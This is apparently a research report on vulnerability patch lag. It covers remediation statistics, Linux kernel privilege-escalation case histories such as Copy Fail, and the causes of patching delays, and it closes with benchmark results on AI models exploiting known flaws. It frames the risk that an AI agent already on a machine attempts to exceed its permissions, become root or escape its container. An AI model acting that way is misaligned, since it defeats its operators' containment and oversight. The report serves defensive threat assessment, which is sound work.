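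The security company Qualys supplied remediation records for that report and published its own longer analysis, *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), which draws on about a billion records of KEV vulnerabilities from November 2021 to October 2025. In the last year of data, the median time from detection to closure was 9 days, and organisations had closed 91% of the instances by the end of that year.

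These figures look incompatible with Verizon's because they measure different things. Verizon seems to count one vulnerability across a whole organisation, while Qualys counts one vulnerability on one machine.

| | Counted by organisation | Counted by machine |
|---|---|---|
| A case is finished when | the last affected machine has the fix | that one machine has the fix |
| Median time from detection, finished cases only | 43 days | 9 days |
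| Share of cases finished | 26% | 91% |

The first column rests on Verizon's phrases "fully remediated" and "full resolution", which make most sense if every affected machine must have the fix.

Suppose a company has 100 servers with the same vulnerability. It patches half of them by day 9 and the last one on day 43. The median time to patch a server is 9 days, but the company takes 43 days to fully remediate the vulnerability. If it forgets one server, it has patched 99% of them and still hasn't fully remediated the vulnerability.

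A high completion rate per machine can likewise go with a low one per organisation. If each machine had a 91% chance of getting the fix, independently of the others, an organisation with 14 affected machines would have about a 27% chance (0.91¹⁴) of fixing them all. The calculation is only illustrative, since real machines aren't independent and neglected ones tend to belong to the same team or organisation.

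Both medians cover only finished cases. Verizon's 43 days can't be the median for all cases, because only 26% were finished. Qualys's 9-day median excludes 47 million instances that were still open. An estimate of what an agent would find on a machine must also count the open cases.

### A survival curve for exploited flaws

Qualys also published survival curves that include the open instances. The curves measure time from when CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue, and each year of data runs from November to October.

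| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Still open, 2022 | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Interpolating in the last column gives a 50% patch time of a little over two weeks. The 90% patch time is just under 280 days, because 9.7% of instances were still open on day 280. Kotzias and colleagues measured 282 days on internet-facing servers almost a decade earlier. The close match is partly chance, since the newer data include laptops and cover only exploited flaws.

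The date of CISA's listing is also a poor substitute for the date of the fix. CISA sometimes lists a flaw years after its fix came out, as it did with the 2015 Linux flaws that it added in August 2026, so a machine that had missed the fix for a decade would still enter the curve at day 0. Organisations had also closed 12% of the 2025 instances before CISA listed the flaw, and Qualys counts these as closed on day 0. The curve therefore measures how organisations respond to CISA's warning, and the patch lag for flaws listed late is much longer than it shows.

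The 9-day median has a similar problem, because the delay is measured from when a scanner first finds the flaw on a machine. If a company builds a server from a two-year-old image and patches it nine days later, the delay is recorded as nine days, although the fix may have been available for two years.

All of these figures cover KEV flaws, which organisations have the strongest reasons to fix quickly. They probably fix other flaws with published exploit code more slowly than the curve shows.

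### How firm is the 9% tail?

Qualys argues that normal procedures will never fix the 47 million instances still open after a year, because the affected machines are too critical to interrupt, are too old, or have no clear owner. The share open fell by only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364, the slowest decline in four years of data.

Some of that flatness may come from the way Qualys counted. A flaw that CISA listed in October 2025 had been public for less than a year when Qualys published the curves in spring 2026. Yet Qualys reports 47.3 million instances open at day 364 and 47.1 million at the end of observation. For the 2024 data, the figures are 15.1 million and 10.7 million, presumably because Qualys followed those machines for longer and some got the fix after more than a year. Qualys seems to have counted instances that were open when the 2025 data ended as open through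 day 364, however recently CISA had listed the flaw. If so, the 9% includes some ordinary late patching. Qualys acknowledges the shorter observation period but expects it to make the tail look slightly better than it is.

Shorter observation could also explain why the average time from detection to closure fell from 32 days in 2024 to 24 in 2025. Qualys takes the drop as evidence that organisations got faster, but the average covers only closed instances, and the slowest cases in the 2025 data had had less time to close. The increase in the share still open at day 28, from 27% to 35%, is more reliable because most flaws had been listed for at least that long.

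Qualys sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and it uses these figures to argue for automation. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, an article on the company's blog, Abbasi (2026) argues that no gradual investment in staff, tools or procedures can close the gap. The survival curves don't support a claim that strong. The share open at day 28 fell from 45% to 27% in two years, which suggests that organisations had not reached a fixed limit. The share rose again in 2025, as the number of records grew by 78%. Part of the growth in records over the four years came from covering more organisations, so the mix of machines may have changed too.

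Verizon's figures also worsened in 2025, but they are only partly independent, because Qualys supplied some of the data. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon blames the growing number of vulnerabilities, and that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. If that surge has given administrators more to patch, the 2026 figures could be worse again.

### Laptops are quick, infrastructure is slow

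The 9-day median also combines kinds of machine with very different closure times. Qualys looked separately at 52 KEV flaws for which it knew when exploitation began. The median time to closure was consistently under 14 days for flaws on laptops and other client machines, but often several months for flaws on infrastructure, which includes application servers, backup systems and network equipment.

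| Product with the flaw | Use | Median days to close | Average days to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Print Spooler | Printing | 13 | 62 |
| Spring | Framework for Java applications | 49 | 266 |
| Jenkins | Building and testing software | 63 | 146 |
| Veeam | Backups | 116 | 196 |
| Oracle WebLogic | Running business applications | 125 | 242 |
| Cisco IOS XE | Operating network equipment | 232 | 263 |

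A single flaw on client machines could generate more than 12 million records, so these machines probably dominate the overall median of nine days, which would make it a poor guide to servers. The 52 flaws are also not a random sample, and Qualys notes that they may over-represent the best-known cases. If publicity speeds up patching, lesser-known flaws on the same systems would stay unpatched even longer.

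Jenkins is the most relevant product in the table because many companies run their build servers with it, and coding agents may work on those servers. Half of the closed instances took more than two months to close, even though attackers were known to be using the flaw. The flaw was in Jenkins, and a company may patch the underlying operating system on a different schedule. Still, a team that leaves Jenkins unpatched for months is unlikely to restart the same server promptly for kernel updates.

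SpoolFool, a local privilege escalation flaw in the Windows Print Spooler, had one of the shortest median patching times. So flaws that need local access don't always take longer to patch, at least when they are in the KEV catalogue and the fix arrives with the monthly Windows updates. The average for SpoolFool was 62 days, nearly five times the median, because some machines took far longer to patch than the typical one.

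### Cloud machines, containers and kernels

Many agents work on rented cloud machines, and the best evidence on these comes from West and Moore. They used the address ranges that Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish to distinguish Ubuntu servers in those clouds from those elsewhere. About a third of the servers were in the three clouds, and these generally got OpenSSH fixes sooner than the rest, with Google's getting them soonest.

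Cloud servers had an advantage only with backported fixes, which they installed quickly once Ubuntu released them. When Ubuntu had no fix, they were no more likely than other servers to move to a newer version of OpenSSH. Most cloud servers had at least one published OpenSSH flaw most of the time.

West and Moore don't establish why cloud servers did better. Customers may replace cloud machines more often, so that each new machine starts with recent software and nobody has to patch the old one. Frequent replacement would help an agent's sandbox only if the image it starts from was also recent.

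Most of the addresses also belong to virtual machines that customers rent. None of these studies measured how quickly the cloud companies patch the physical hosts that run those machines.

None of these studies measured container images or running kernels, the two things that matter most for an agent in a container. Kernels are probably patched more slowly than the OpenSSH results suggest. A kernel update usually takes effect only after a full restart, so an administrator who installs both updates on the same day may have the OpenSSH fix active weeks before the kernel fix.

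Counting flaws in container images would not supply the missing data, because an image can be fully up to date while the host's kernel is old.

A direct measurement would record which kernel each host is running, including the distributor's patch number, and compare it with the date the distributor released each fix. Recording only the main version number would repeat the error West and Moore found with OpenSSH, since distributors backport kernel fixes too. Outsiders can't collect this information by scanning, but a company that runs agents can easily get it from its own hosts.

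## Case histories of privilege escalation flaws in Linux

Studies of large numbers of machines rarely separate privilege escalation flaws from other kinds, and none of those described so far recorded which kernels were running. Dated histories of single flaws provide some of the missing detail. They show whether a delay occurred because the original project didn't have a fix yet, the distributor hadn't shipped it, or the owner hadn't installed it. They can't show how quickly a typical machine gets a fix.

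The best-documented recent case is Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), an April 2026 flaw that lets someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine become root. It affects nearly every mainstream distribution with a kernel built since 2017. Akamai suggested a workaround.

### Copy Fail from report to exploit

Most of the dates below come from Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026). A notice from UCLA's security office, *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), matches it on the main ones.

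| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the kernel fix |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | A researcher privately reports the flaw to the kernel developers | – |
| 1 April | The developers add the fix to the main kernel source | 0 |
| 22 April | The flaw gets its CVE number, and Red Hat rates it Moderate | 21 |
| 25 April | The kernel's CVE team gives it a CVSS score of 7.8 | 24 |
| 29 April | The researchers disclose the flaw, and a working exploit is public within a day | 28 |
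| 1 May | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue | 30 |
| 4 May | Red Hat ships its first fix | 33 |

The kernel developers fixed the flaw in nine days. The fix was then visible in the public source code for 28 days before the researchers explained what it was for.

On 30 April, when the exploit was already public, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, warned in *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) that no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel. It noted one exception, Ubuntu 26.04, which did not have the flaw. On other releases, a machine could still be vulnerable after an administrator had installed every available update. An agent running under an ordinary account on such a machine could probably have used the published code to become root. UCLA noted reports of real attacks the same day, and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* warned that a working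 exploit was in the wild.

CERT-EU advised starting with build servers and the machines that run containers. Agents often work on these machines, and UCLA warned that a program could use the flaw to escape from a container to its host. But in *Linux Kernel local root exploits CVE-2026-31431, -43284, -43500*, a post for the open-source cloud project Sovereign Cloud Stack, Garloff points out that the flaw does not break the isolation between a virtual machine and its host.

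### Why distributors were not ready

The kernel project does not tell distributors which of its fixes are urgent. Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote on the oss-security mailing list (Greg KH, 2026) that the security team's role ends once a fix is in the main source, and that the team makes no announcements. A separate group of volunteers assigns CVE numbers. In a later message, he said that this usually happens a month or so after the fix reaches a public release, unless somebody asks for a number sooner. The CVE entry reuses the developers' note on the change, which in this case contained no hint that an ordinary user could become root.

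He also argued that distributors did have a signal, because Copy Fail was one of the few flaws that the kernel team had scored. Solar Designer (2026), replying on the same list, found from the records that the team had scored 168 flaws that Saturday. The scores ran from 7.1 to 9.8, so Copy Fail's 7.8 didn't stand out, and it was also typical for a local flaw. Red Hat had rated the flaw Moderate three days earlier and didn't speed up its fix until the researchers went public.

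The researchers could have warned distributors themselves through linux-distros, a private mailing list for such warnings. The kernel project's instructions discourage this, and Greg KH said that he does not want anyone to contact the list because it causes more trouble than it is worth. The security company Qualys had already stopped using it. As Solar Designer recalls, Qualys said in March 2026 that the list's members had tested its patches thoroughly and prepared updates in advance, but that the policies of the list and the kernel's security team had become too hard to reconcile. Qualys said it would deal only with the security team from then on.

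Solar Designer asked the kernel team to give distributors about a week's notice of the few flaws it knows will become prominent. With a week's notice of Copy Fail, many distributors could probably have had updates ready on 29 April, since Red Hat shipped its first fix five days after it decided to hurry and other distributors were about as quick.

Kroah-Hartman proposes that distributors instead follow the kernel project's stable releases, the regular small updates it publishes for each supported version, so that they get security fixes without needing to know which ones matter. Release 6.18.22 already contained the fix, according to Garloff, but Amazon's fixed kernel of 5 May was 6.18.20 with the fix added. This partly supports his proposal, since Amazon's customers might have been safe sooner if Amazon had kept up with the stable releases.

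Older kernel versions, which many servers run, seem to have received the fix later. Determinate Systems' *CVE-2026-31431 (CVSS3 7.8 High) "Copy Fail* (2026), a small distributor's status page covering 29 April to 1 May, listed fixed releases only for kernels 6.18, 6.19 and 7.0. The company had to patch kernel 6.12 itself. A distributor that had installed every 6.12 release would probably still have been shipping a vulnerable kernel when the exploit came out.

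### When the fixes shipped

Most distributors released fixes within days of the flaw becoming public. Debian's *CVE-2026-31431* identifies the advisories containing its fixes. Linux Compatible (2026) listed the Debian 13 advisory alongside updates dated 30 April, and a forum post by Alexzee (2026), *Debian 13 Trixie Emails from the Debian Security Team*, reproduces the Debian 12 advisory, dated 1 May. SUSE fixed one version of SUSE Linux Micro late on 1 May (*Security update for the Linux Kernel*, 2026) and the next version the following morning. AWS's *ALAS2023-2026-1649* (2026) gives the date of Amazon's fix.

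| System | Date of fix | Days after the kernel fix | Days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 | About 30 April | 29 | 1 |
| Debian 12 | 1 May | 30 | 2 |
| SUSE Linux Micro 6.1 | 1 May | 30 | 2 |
| SUSE Linux Micro 6.2 | 2 May | 31 | 3 |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 | 4 May | 33 | 5 |
| Amazon Linux 2023, kernel 6.18 | 5 May | 34 | 6 |

Ubuntu's dates are less clear because it released a stopgap on the day of disclosure, which switched off the affected part of the kernel, and fixed kernels later. Nestor (2026), in *Copy Fail Linux Kernel Vulnerability Now Patched in Debian, Ubuntu, and Others*, counted Ubuntu and AlmaLinux as patched by 3 May, but for Ubuntu this may mean only the stopgap. Ubuntu's *USN-8277-1* (2026), a kernel update that includes the fix, is dated 19 May, 48 days after the original project's fix.

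Microsoft's Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) runs a Linux kernel on Windows computers, including many developers' laptops. GCVE's database entry *Microsoft WSL is also vulnerable* (2026) recorded on 30 April that WSL had the flaw. NT Compatible's *WSL 2.7.8 Pre-Release Fixes Hosts File Crash and Updates the Kernel* (2026) reports that by June a test version of WSL used kernel 6.18.33. That kernel is new enough to include the fix, though an earlier WSL release may have had it too. WSL normally runs its kernel in a virtual machine, so root there does not by itself give administrator rights on Windows. Still, a developer's fully patched Windows laptop could be running a vulnerable Linux kernel.

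### No count of unpatched machines

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many machines stayed vulnerable to Copy Fail after the fixes shipped. Internet scans rarely reveal the kernel version, and no company with software on customers' servers seems to have published a survival curve for this flaw.

The available evidence concerns what owners had to do. Ubuntu has installed security updates automatically by default since version 16.04, normally within 24 hours, as Stanescu (2026) notes in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)*. An Ubuntu server that was not restarted could still run the vulnerable kernel for months with the fix on its disk, protected only if the stopgap had worked.

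Owners who used ready-made images also had to wait for the maintainers of those images to update them. Garloff reported on 8 May that the standard images for Sovereign Cloud Stack's container clusters were vulnerable and that the project would rebuild them once fixed kernels were available. Each customer would then have to replace the machines in its cluster.

US federal agencies had until 15 May to address the flaw, according to GCVE (2026). That was 14 days after CISA listed it but only 11 days after Red Hat's first fix. Agencies could also comply by applying the vendor's workaround, so full compliance would not have guaranteed that every machine had a fixed kernel.

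Qualys's curve for exploited flaws in general is the nearest substitute for a count of machines still vulnerable to Copy Fail. It shows 35% of instances still open 28 days after CISA listed a flaw. If Copy Fail followed that curve, about a third of affected machines were still vulnerable at the end of May. Owners may have patched faster because of the heavy publicity, or slower because of the need to restart.

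### More flaws within two weeks

By 8 May, owners who had promptly patched Copy Fail faced a second public flaw, Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500). Like Copy Fail, it gives an ordinary user root and affects most Linux systems with kernels from the last nine years. Someone had noticed the first patches and worked out their purpose, which ended the planned period of secrecy before distributors could test their updates. Garloff reports that the kernel project had released only part of the fix by 8 May and finished it for the newest kernels on 11 May. AlmaLinux had shipped fixed kernels by then.

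Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) followed on 13 May. Two days later the kernel project had not merged a fix, though AlmaLinux had published a patched kernel for testing. The workaround for Dirty Frag also covered Fragnesia, but it disabled a common type of VPN connection, so not everyone could use it.

A Red Hat server whose owner installed the Copy Fail fix on Monday 4 May and restarted at once would probably have been vulnerable to Dirty Frag by that Friday.

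Garloff expects more such runs. Researchers now use AI tools to search for flaws related to one already found, and several teams may race to publish first. Others use AI to examine merged kernel fixes for security problems, so leaving a fix unlabelled no longer hides it. If he is right, quiet periods as long as Copy Fail's 28 days will become rare. Distributors would still need days to adapt and test each fix, but attackers would know about the flaw for more of that time.

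### October's flaws, public before a fix

In October 2026, details of several Linux flaws became public before fixes were ready to ship. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which collects vulnerability reports from researchers, sent six reports to maintainers and public mailing lists on 20 and 21 October. One of them, ZDI-CAN-33367, is a local privilege escalation flaw with a score of 7.8. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a working exploit was public before the flaw had a CVE number or a merged fix.

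The support company TuxCare confirmed that the exploit worked on these systems:

- AlmaLinux 8, 9 and 10
- CloudLinux 9 and 10
- Debian 12 and 13
- Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04

The earlier fix for Dirty Frag did not cover this flaw, so machines fully patched in May were vulnerable too. As of 23 October, AlmaLinux's fixed kernels were in testing but had not reached production.

Only one of the other five reports concerned local privilege escalation. That flaw, ZDI-CAN-34068, affects the kernel's VMware graphics driver and scored 8.8. It had no patch, and only the report's title was public. When the security company Sysdig published its analysis on 24 October, several of the six flaws had no fix in any released kernel, though nobody had reported attacks using them.

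### Up to date and still vulnerable

The Linux flaws that CISA flagged in September 2026 were at a later stage of patching. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Linux users beware*, reported three flaws on 22 September, urged users to patch them immediately and noted that two also had workarounds. If fixes were available for all three, any machine still exposed was so mainly because its owner had not installed them. The 2015 flaws that CISA had listed in August are a more extreme case of this delay.

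All of these delays leave the machine vulnerable, but they differ in who can end them and in whether a routine check for missing updates would detect the problem.

| Reason the flaw is open | Example | Who has to act | Result of a check for missing updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix exists | ZDI-CAN-33367 on 21 October | The original project | Nothing missing |
| The distributor has not shipped the fix | Copy Fail on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, from 1 April to 4 May | The distributor | Nothing missing |
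| The owner has not installed the fix | The 2015 flaws that CISA listed in August 2026 | The owner | Update missing |

Distributors can sometimes act before the original project does, as AlmaLinux did with its test kernel for Fragnesia. Failing to restart after installing a patched kernel counts as part of the owner's delay, although checking only the installed packages will not reveal it.

As with Ubuntu's OpenSSH fixes, the measured patch lag depends on the starting date. If the owner of a Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 server installed the Copy Fail fix and restarted on 5 May, the lag was one day from Red Hat's release and 34 days from the kernel project's. Estimates of what an agent can reach should count from the original project's fix. Public flaws that have no fix should be counted separately.

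### Cases chosen for being notable

None of these flaws is typical. Garloff writes that the Linux kernel has several local privilege escalation flaws a year, most of which affect few users and are hard to exploit. Sovereign Cloud Stack does not normally report them, but it made an exception for Copy Fail and Dirty Frag because they affected most Linux users and were easy to exploit. We therefore can't infer from case histories how many usable flaws a given machine has, or how long a flaw usually stays open.

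These case histories probably overstate the distributors' delay for serious flaws, because disclosures that go wrong attract the most attention. When Qualys gave the distributors' list advance notice, the distributors could prepare their updates beforehand, and the timeline of a flaw handled that way is much less eventful. For lesser flaws, the case histories may understate the delay. Red Hat hurried its Copy Fail fix even though the flaw was rated below Critical, and a flaw without a name or a public exploit is unlikely to get the same treatment.

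Distributors may never fix some flaws. SUSE now states that it will no longer fix every CVE in the Linux kernel and will leave some classes of bug unfixed. Many of those bugs may be harmless, but any harmful ones will remain on supported, fully updated machines until the customer moves to a newer kernel.

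## Interviews and records on why patches wait

Scans and remediation records show how long machines go unpatched, but rarely why. The reasons help predict whether machines that run AI agents are patched faster than average. If patches are delayed mainly because restarting a server would interrupt a hospital's work, a disposable sandbox should be patched much faster. If they are delayed because nobody is sure who maintains the server, one that a development team set up for its agents could be patched more slowly.

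### Late tasks at an Australian health agency

In *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022) studied an Australian state health agency and the American multinational that patched the operating systems of the agency's 1,500 servers. Staff from both organisations met every two weeks and kept spreadsheets of patching tasks, with dates and notes on each decision. The researchers analysed entries from October 2016 to May 2021 and observed 66 of the meetings.

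The researchers counted a task as late if it took longer than the agency's own standard, such as one week for testing a patch or two weeks for deploying it. Of the 232 closed tasks, 132 were late and 57 were on time. They excluded the other 43 for reasons such as duplication or a missing end date. In the notes on the late tasks, they found 417 mentions of nine causes, or about three mentions per task.

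| Cause | Share of mentions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coordination | 24.9% | A customer doesn't reply about a new time for patching |
| Late information or other input | 16.8% | A team is still waiting for a vulnerability scan |
| Complexity of patches | 13.7% | A patch conflicts with old software |
| Work that needs a human expert | 13.4% | Someone has to find out why an installation failed |
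| Lack of staff, time or equipment | 9.6% | The person responsible is on leave |
| Internal approvals and schedules | 7.4% | The organisation has a freeze on changes |
| Limits on downtime | 6.0% | A customer asks to postpone a restart |
| Limitations of tools | 4.6% | A scanner misses a vulnerability |
| Poor planning or execution | 3.6% | Nobody restarts the server after installation |

The last percentage is the remainder after the other eight. All nine are shares of mentions, so they understate the share of tasks each cause affected. Limits on downtime account for about 25 mentions. If each mention came from a different task, these limits delayed nearly one late task in five. Restarts also caused some of the coordination delays, because customers were often slow to approve the downtime.

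Deployment accounted for 54% of the late tasks, while testing and post-installation checks accounted for 15% each. But the longest delays, averaging 3.6 months, were in testing and in the earlier work of finding and ranking vulnerabilities.

These averages are a poor guide to patch lag, because a task could be much larger than a single patch. One task, replacing old versions of Internet Explorer, took 11 months, although the agency's standard allowed a week. The spreadsheets probably also over-represent patches that ran into trouble, since routine ones needed little discussion at the meetings. The averages also exclude the 36 tasks that were still open, which may include some of the slowest.

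### From inventory to restart

Before an organisation can install a fix, someone has to know which machines need it. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025), a synthesis of academic and industry work on the incentives for and against patching, lists incomplete inventories among five main reasons vulnerabilities stay open. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had no proper inventory and relied on individual developers to hear about new patches. *Software Security Patch Management under EU Regulations* (Daswani, 2025), a master's thesis based on 12 interviews, found that unclear ownership of systems was a persistent cause of delay. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026), a review of 57 studies of practitioners, found that uncertainty about who is responsible was one of the most persistent problems.

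The organisation also depends on its vendors for the fix and for help when the fix fails. *Not as easy as just update* (Jenkins, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 28% of 220 system administrators surveyed in 2021 managed software that its vendor no longer supported. Open-source projects can be slow too. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) identifies late reporting to the US vulnerability database, misjudged severity and a lack of active maintenance as the most common reasons for long delays. In one case the public disclosure came more than a year after the patch, so until then administrators had little reason to hurry.

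The next step is testing whether the patch breaks anything. Only 36% of the administrators surveyed by Jenkins and colleagues had a dedicated test environment. About half used staged deployment, installing a patch on a few machines before the rest, and 12% did no testing. Staged deployment limits the damage from a bad patch but delays the patch on the remaining machines even when nothing goes wrong.

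Someone then has to approve the installation and find a time for it. In the survey, 81% of administrators said that they or their team made the final decision, and only 18% mentioned a manager or executive. Formal approval may be a smaller obstacle in most organisations than it was at the Australian agency, where decisions passed through several teams. But 72% of the administrators usually or always agreed a time with the people affected. At the agency, somebody proposed on 10 May 2019 moving one server's patching slot because it clashed with a backup, and five weeks later the business side had not replied. Later that year, a freeze on changes pushed November's patches into December, and the team cancelled the round planned for December.

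Restarts can also be difficult to arrange. The agency usually allowed four hours for patching, which was too short for patches that needed several restarts. One participant said that staff always phoned the ambulance service before patching its systems, even after getting approval. In an earlier survey of 67 administrators, 88% named scheduling downtime as an obstacle (Tiefenau, Häring and colleagues, 2020, *Security, Availability, and Multiple Information Sources*).

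### Deadlines and good intentions

Regulators can speed up patching, but only to a degree. *Speedrunning the Maze* (ten Napel, van Eeten and Parkin, 2025) examines seven years of patching records from a large organisation that faced legal deadlines for a small set of severe vulnerabilities. When an advisory required patching, the median time to finish was 13.2 days. The organisation finished within 48 hours in 16% of cases and within three weeks in 62%. The number of teams and people involved explained some of the variation, which supports the Australian finding about coordination with a more direct measurement.

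Nurse considers regulation and pressure from business partners among the strongest incentives to patch, but notes that governments tend to issue specific orders only for the most serious flaws. Daswani found that EU rules without fixed deadlines sped up patching in companies used to regulation, but that companies could also comply by reducing the risk in other ways while a critical flaw stayed open.

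Administrators say they respond to vulnerabilities promptly. Bondar and Assal (2026), in *Security issues should be addressed immediately regardless of who created it*, surveyed 124 administrators in early 2023. Half said they began work on a vulnerability within a few hours of discovering it, and 85% said their organisation allowed enough time for security updates. They ranked severity above disruption and ease of repair when choosing what to fix first. Cyentia's remediation records don't fit that account very well, because flaws with the highest severity scores were among the slowest to close. Part of the discrepancy may arise because administrators can start work within hours and still finish weeks later. The survey may also have attracted unusually conscientious administrators.

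### When waiting is sensible

A new patch is riskiest on the day it comes out, because nobody knows yet what it will break. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (Jenkins et al., 2023) describes how administrators discover problems gradually as they install the patch on many different systems. An administrator who waits can learn from other people's failures and perhaps install a corrected version, but the machine remains vulnerable in the meantime. The paper cites Beattie and colleagues, who weighed these risks in a 2002 model and found that the best times to patch were 10 and 30 days after release.

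Patches do sometimes break systems. Jenkins and colleagues also cite a 2007 survey in which 50 administrators reported that an average of 8.6% of patches failed. At that rate, an administrator who installs one patch a month has about a two in three chance of at least one failure within a year. Removing a failed patch can reopen the flaw, and 22% of the administrators in the 2021 survey said they would immediately uninstall a patch that caused errors. Nurse gives the example of the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers at hospitals, airlines and banks in 2024, at an estimated cost of $5.4 billion in the United States. That update was for a security product and did not fix a vulnerability, but it is an understandable reason to be wary of installing any update on every machine at once.

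Nurse also cites research suggesting that most registered vulnerabilities are never exploited. So doing nothing can be a plausible strategy if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw in a particular organisation. A team with hundreds of open flaws and few staff can reasonably use that likelihood to decide what can wait.

However, the figures that support waiting are old. More than half of the administrators in the 2020 survey considered errors after an update a minor concern, so patches may have become more reliable. Nurse cites a Qualys finding that attackers exploited 25% of high-risk vulnerabilities on the day of publication. A fixed wait of 10 or 30 days looks hard to defend for a flaw like Copy Fail, which had a public exploit within a day of disclosure.

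### Untrusted code already on the machine

When an agent uses a machine, the estimate of how likely an attack is changes. The risk of a faulty patch and the disruption from a restart stay the same, and a flaw that is very hard to exploit remains hard to exploit.

For a local flaw, that estimate combines the chance that an attacker gets to run code on the machine with the chance that they then use the flaw. On a well-protected internal server, the first chance may be so small that waiting a month to patch adds almost no risk. ISACA's *Practical Patch Management and Mitigation* reflects this reasoning when it suggests that systems directly reachable from outside may be most in need of patching, "barring insider attacks". An agent already has an insider's access, so the first part of the estimate becomes the chance that it tries to exceed its permissions.

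That chance could also be very small, and waiting would then be about as sensible as before. But an agent may carry out many tasks. In an invented example, an agent that makes such an attempt in one task in 100,000 and carries out 10,000 tasks a year has about a 9.5% chance of making at least one attempt that year. If an outsider's chance of getting in was 1% a year, the agent has made an attempted attack roughly ten times as likely, and a delay that was reasonable before may no longer be.

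The argument that attackers probably won't find the flaw is even weaker. An outsider has to pick out the organisation and then the machine, whereas an agent is already on the machine and can usually list the installed software and the kernel version. The low overall rate of exploitation is also less reassuring than it looks, because it reflects what attackers chose to do with the access they had. It is still evidence that many flaws are impractical to exploit, but it doesn't show how many an agent could exploit from an ordinary account.

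Nurse notes that overworked teams may use virtual patching as a temporary protection, which typically means blocking attempts to exploit a flaw before they reach the vulnerable software. If the block works on network traffic, it does little against a program already running on the machine, such as an agent. A workaround that switches off the vulnerable component, like Ubuntu's stopgap for Copy Fail, can protect against both outsiders and agents.

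### Expectations for machines that run agents

None of these studies covers developers' laptops or servers set aside for agents separately. The Australian records cover two organisations working under one contract. The surveys rely on administrators' self-reports, and Jenkins and colleagues recruited theirs largely through online forums. Their fieldwork also predates the widespread use of coding agents. How long patches wait on agents' machines therefore has to be inferred from the causes of delay.

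Operators should have little reason to delay patching disposable sandboxes, since these need no restart and the operator can go back to the old image if a new one breaks something. One administrator surveyed by Bondar and Assal expected containers to make updates easier and quicker. That is probably true of the images, but it may not be true of the host's kernel, since restarting the host interrupts every container on it.

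The host has much the same problem as the hospital servers, and some of the same remedies apply. The Australian teams patched servers in batches and used backup servers to keep services running during restarts. A company with spare hosts could send new agent tasks to them, wait for the current tasks to finish and then restart the original host. A company with a single busy build server would have to stop everyone's work and might well postpone the restart until after the next software release.

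Laptop patching depends more on the user. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that when people take work laptops home, they may be left to install patches themselves. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight, when a restart would otherwise cause the least trouble, has a new reason to postpone restarting.

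## Tests of AI models on vulnerabilities already known

How hard it is for an agent to exploit an unpatched flaw depends largely on what other people have published. If a working exploit is public, the agent may only need to adapt it to the machine. If only the fix or an advisory is public, the agent has to work out what was wrong and write the exploit itself. If nothing is public, it has to find the flaw first. A flaw can pass through these stages quickly. For example, an exploit for Copy Fail appeared within a day of the flaw's disclosure.

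In 2024, Fang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of a small set of known flaws. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that such studies gave the model a description of each flaw and did not separate understanding the flaw from building the exploit. Later tests use harder targets, mainly operating-system kernels and browser engines, so their lower success rates don't mean that models have got worse.

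### A crash is not control

Most of the flaws in these later tests are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Triggering such an error often just crashes the program. To gain control, an attacker has to use the error to make the program do something specific, such as granting root. An agent that crashes the kernel it runs on stops everything on the machine, probably including itself, without gaining any rights, and may prompt an administrator to investigate.

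*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far nine models could get toward exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, a model received a description and the fix, but no exploit. The researchers graded 16 steps, in five groups that range from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Each model had three attempts per flaw, each with up to 300 rounds of thinking and tool use. For six of the models, the table shows the number of flaws on which the model reached each group at least once.

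| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained limited memory access | Got past the engine's sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

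Mythos Preview was the only one of the nine models not available to the public, because Anthropic had restricted it to selected partners. The best of the eight public models triggered about two-thirds of the flaws, but none of the eight ran its own code in this setup. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when Lee and Brumley used it in OpenAI's command-line tool. The public models often stalled well before the round limit, so raising the limit alone would probably not have helped them much.

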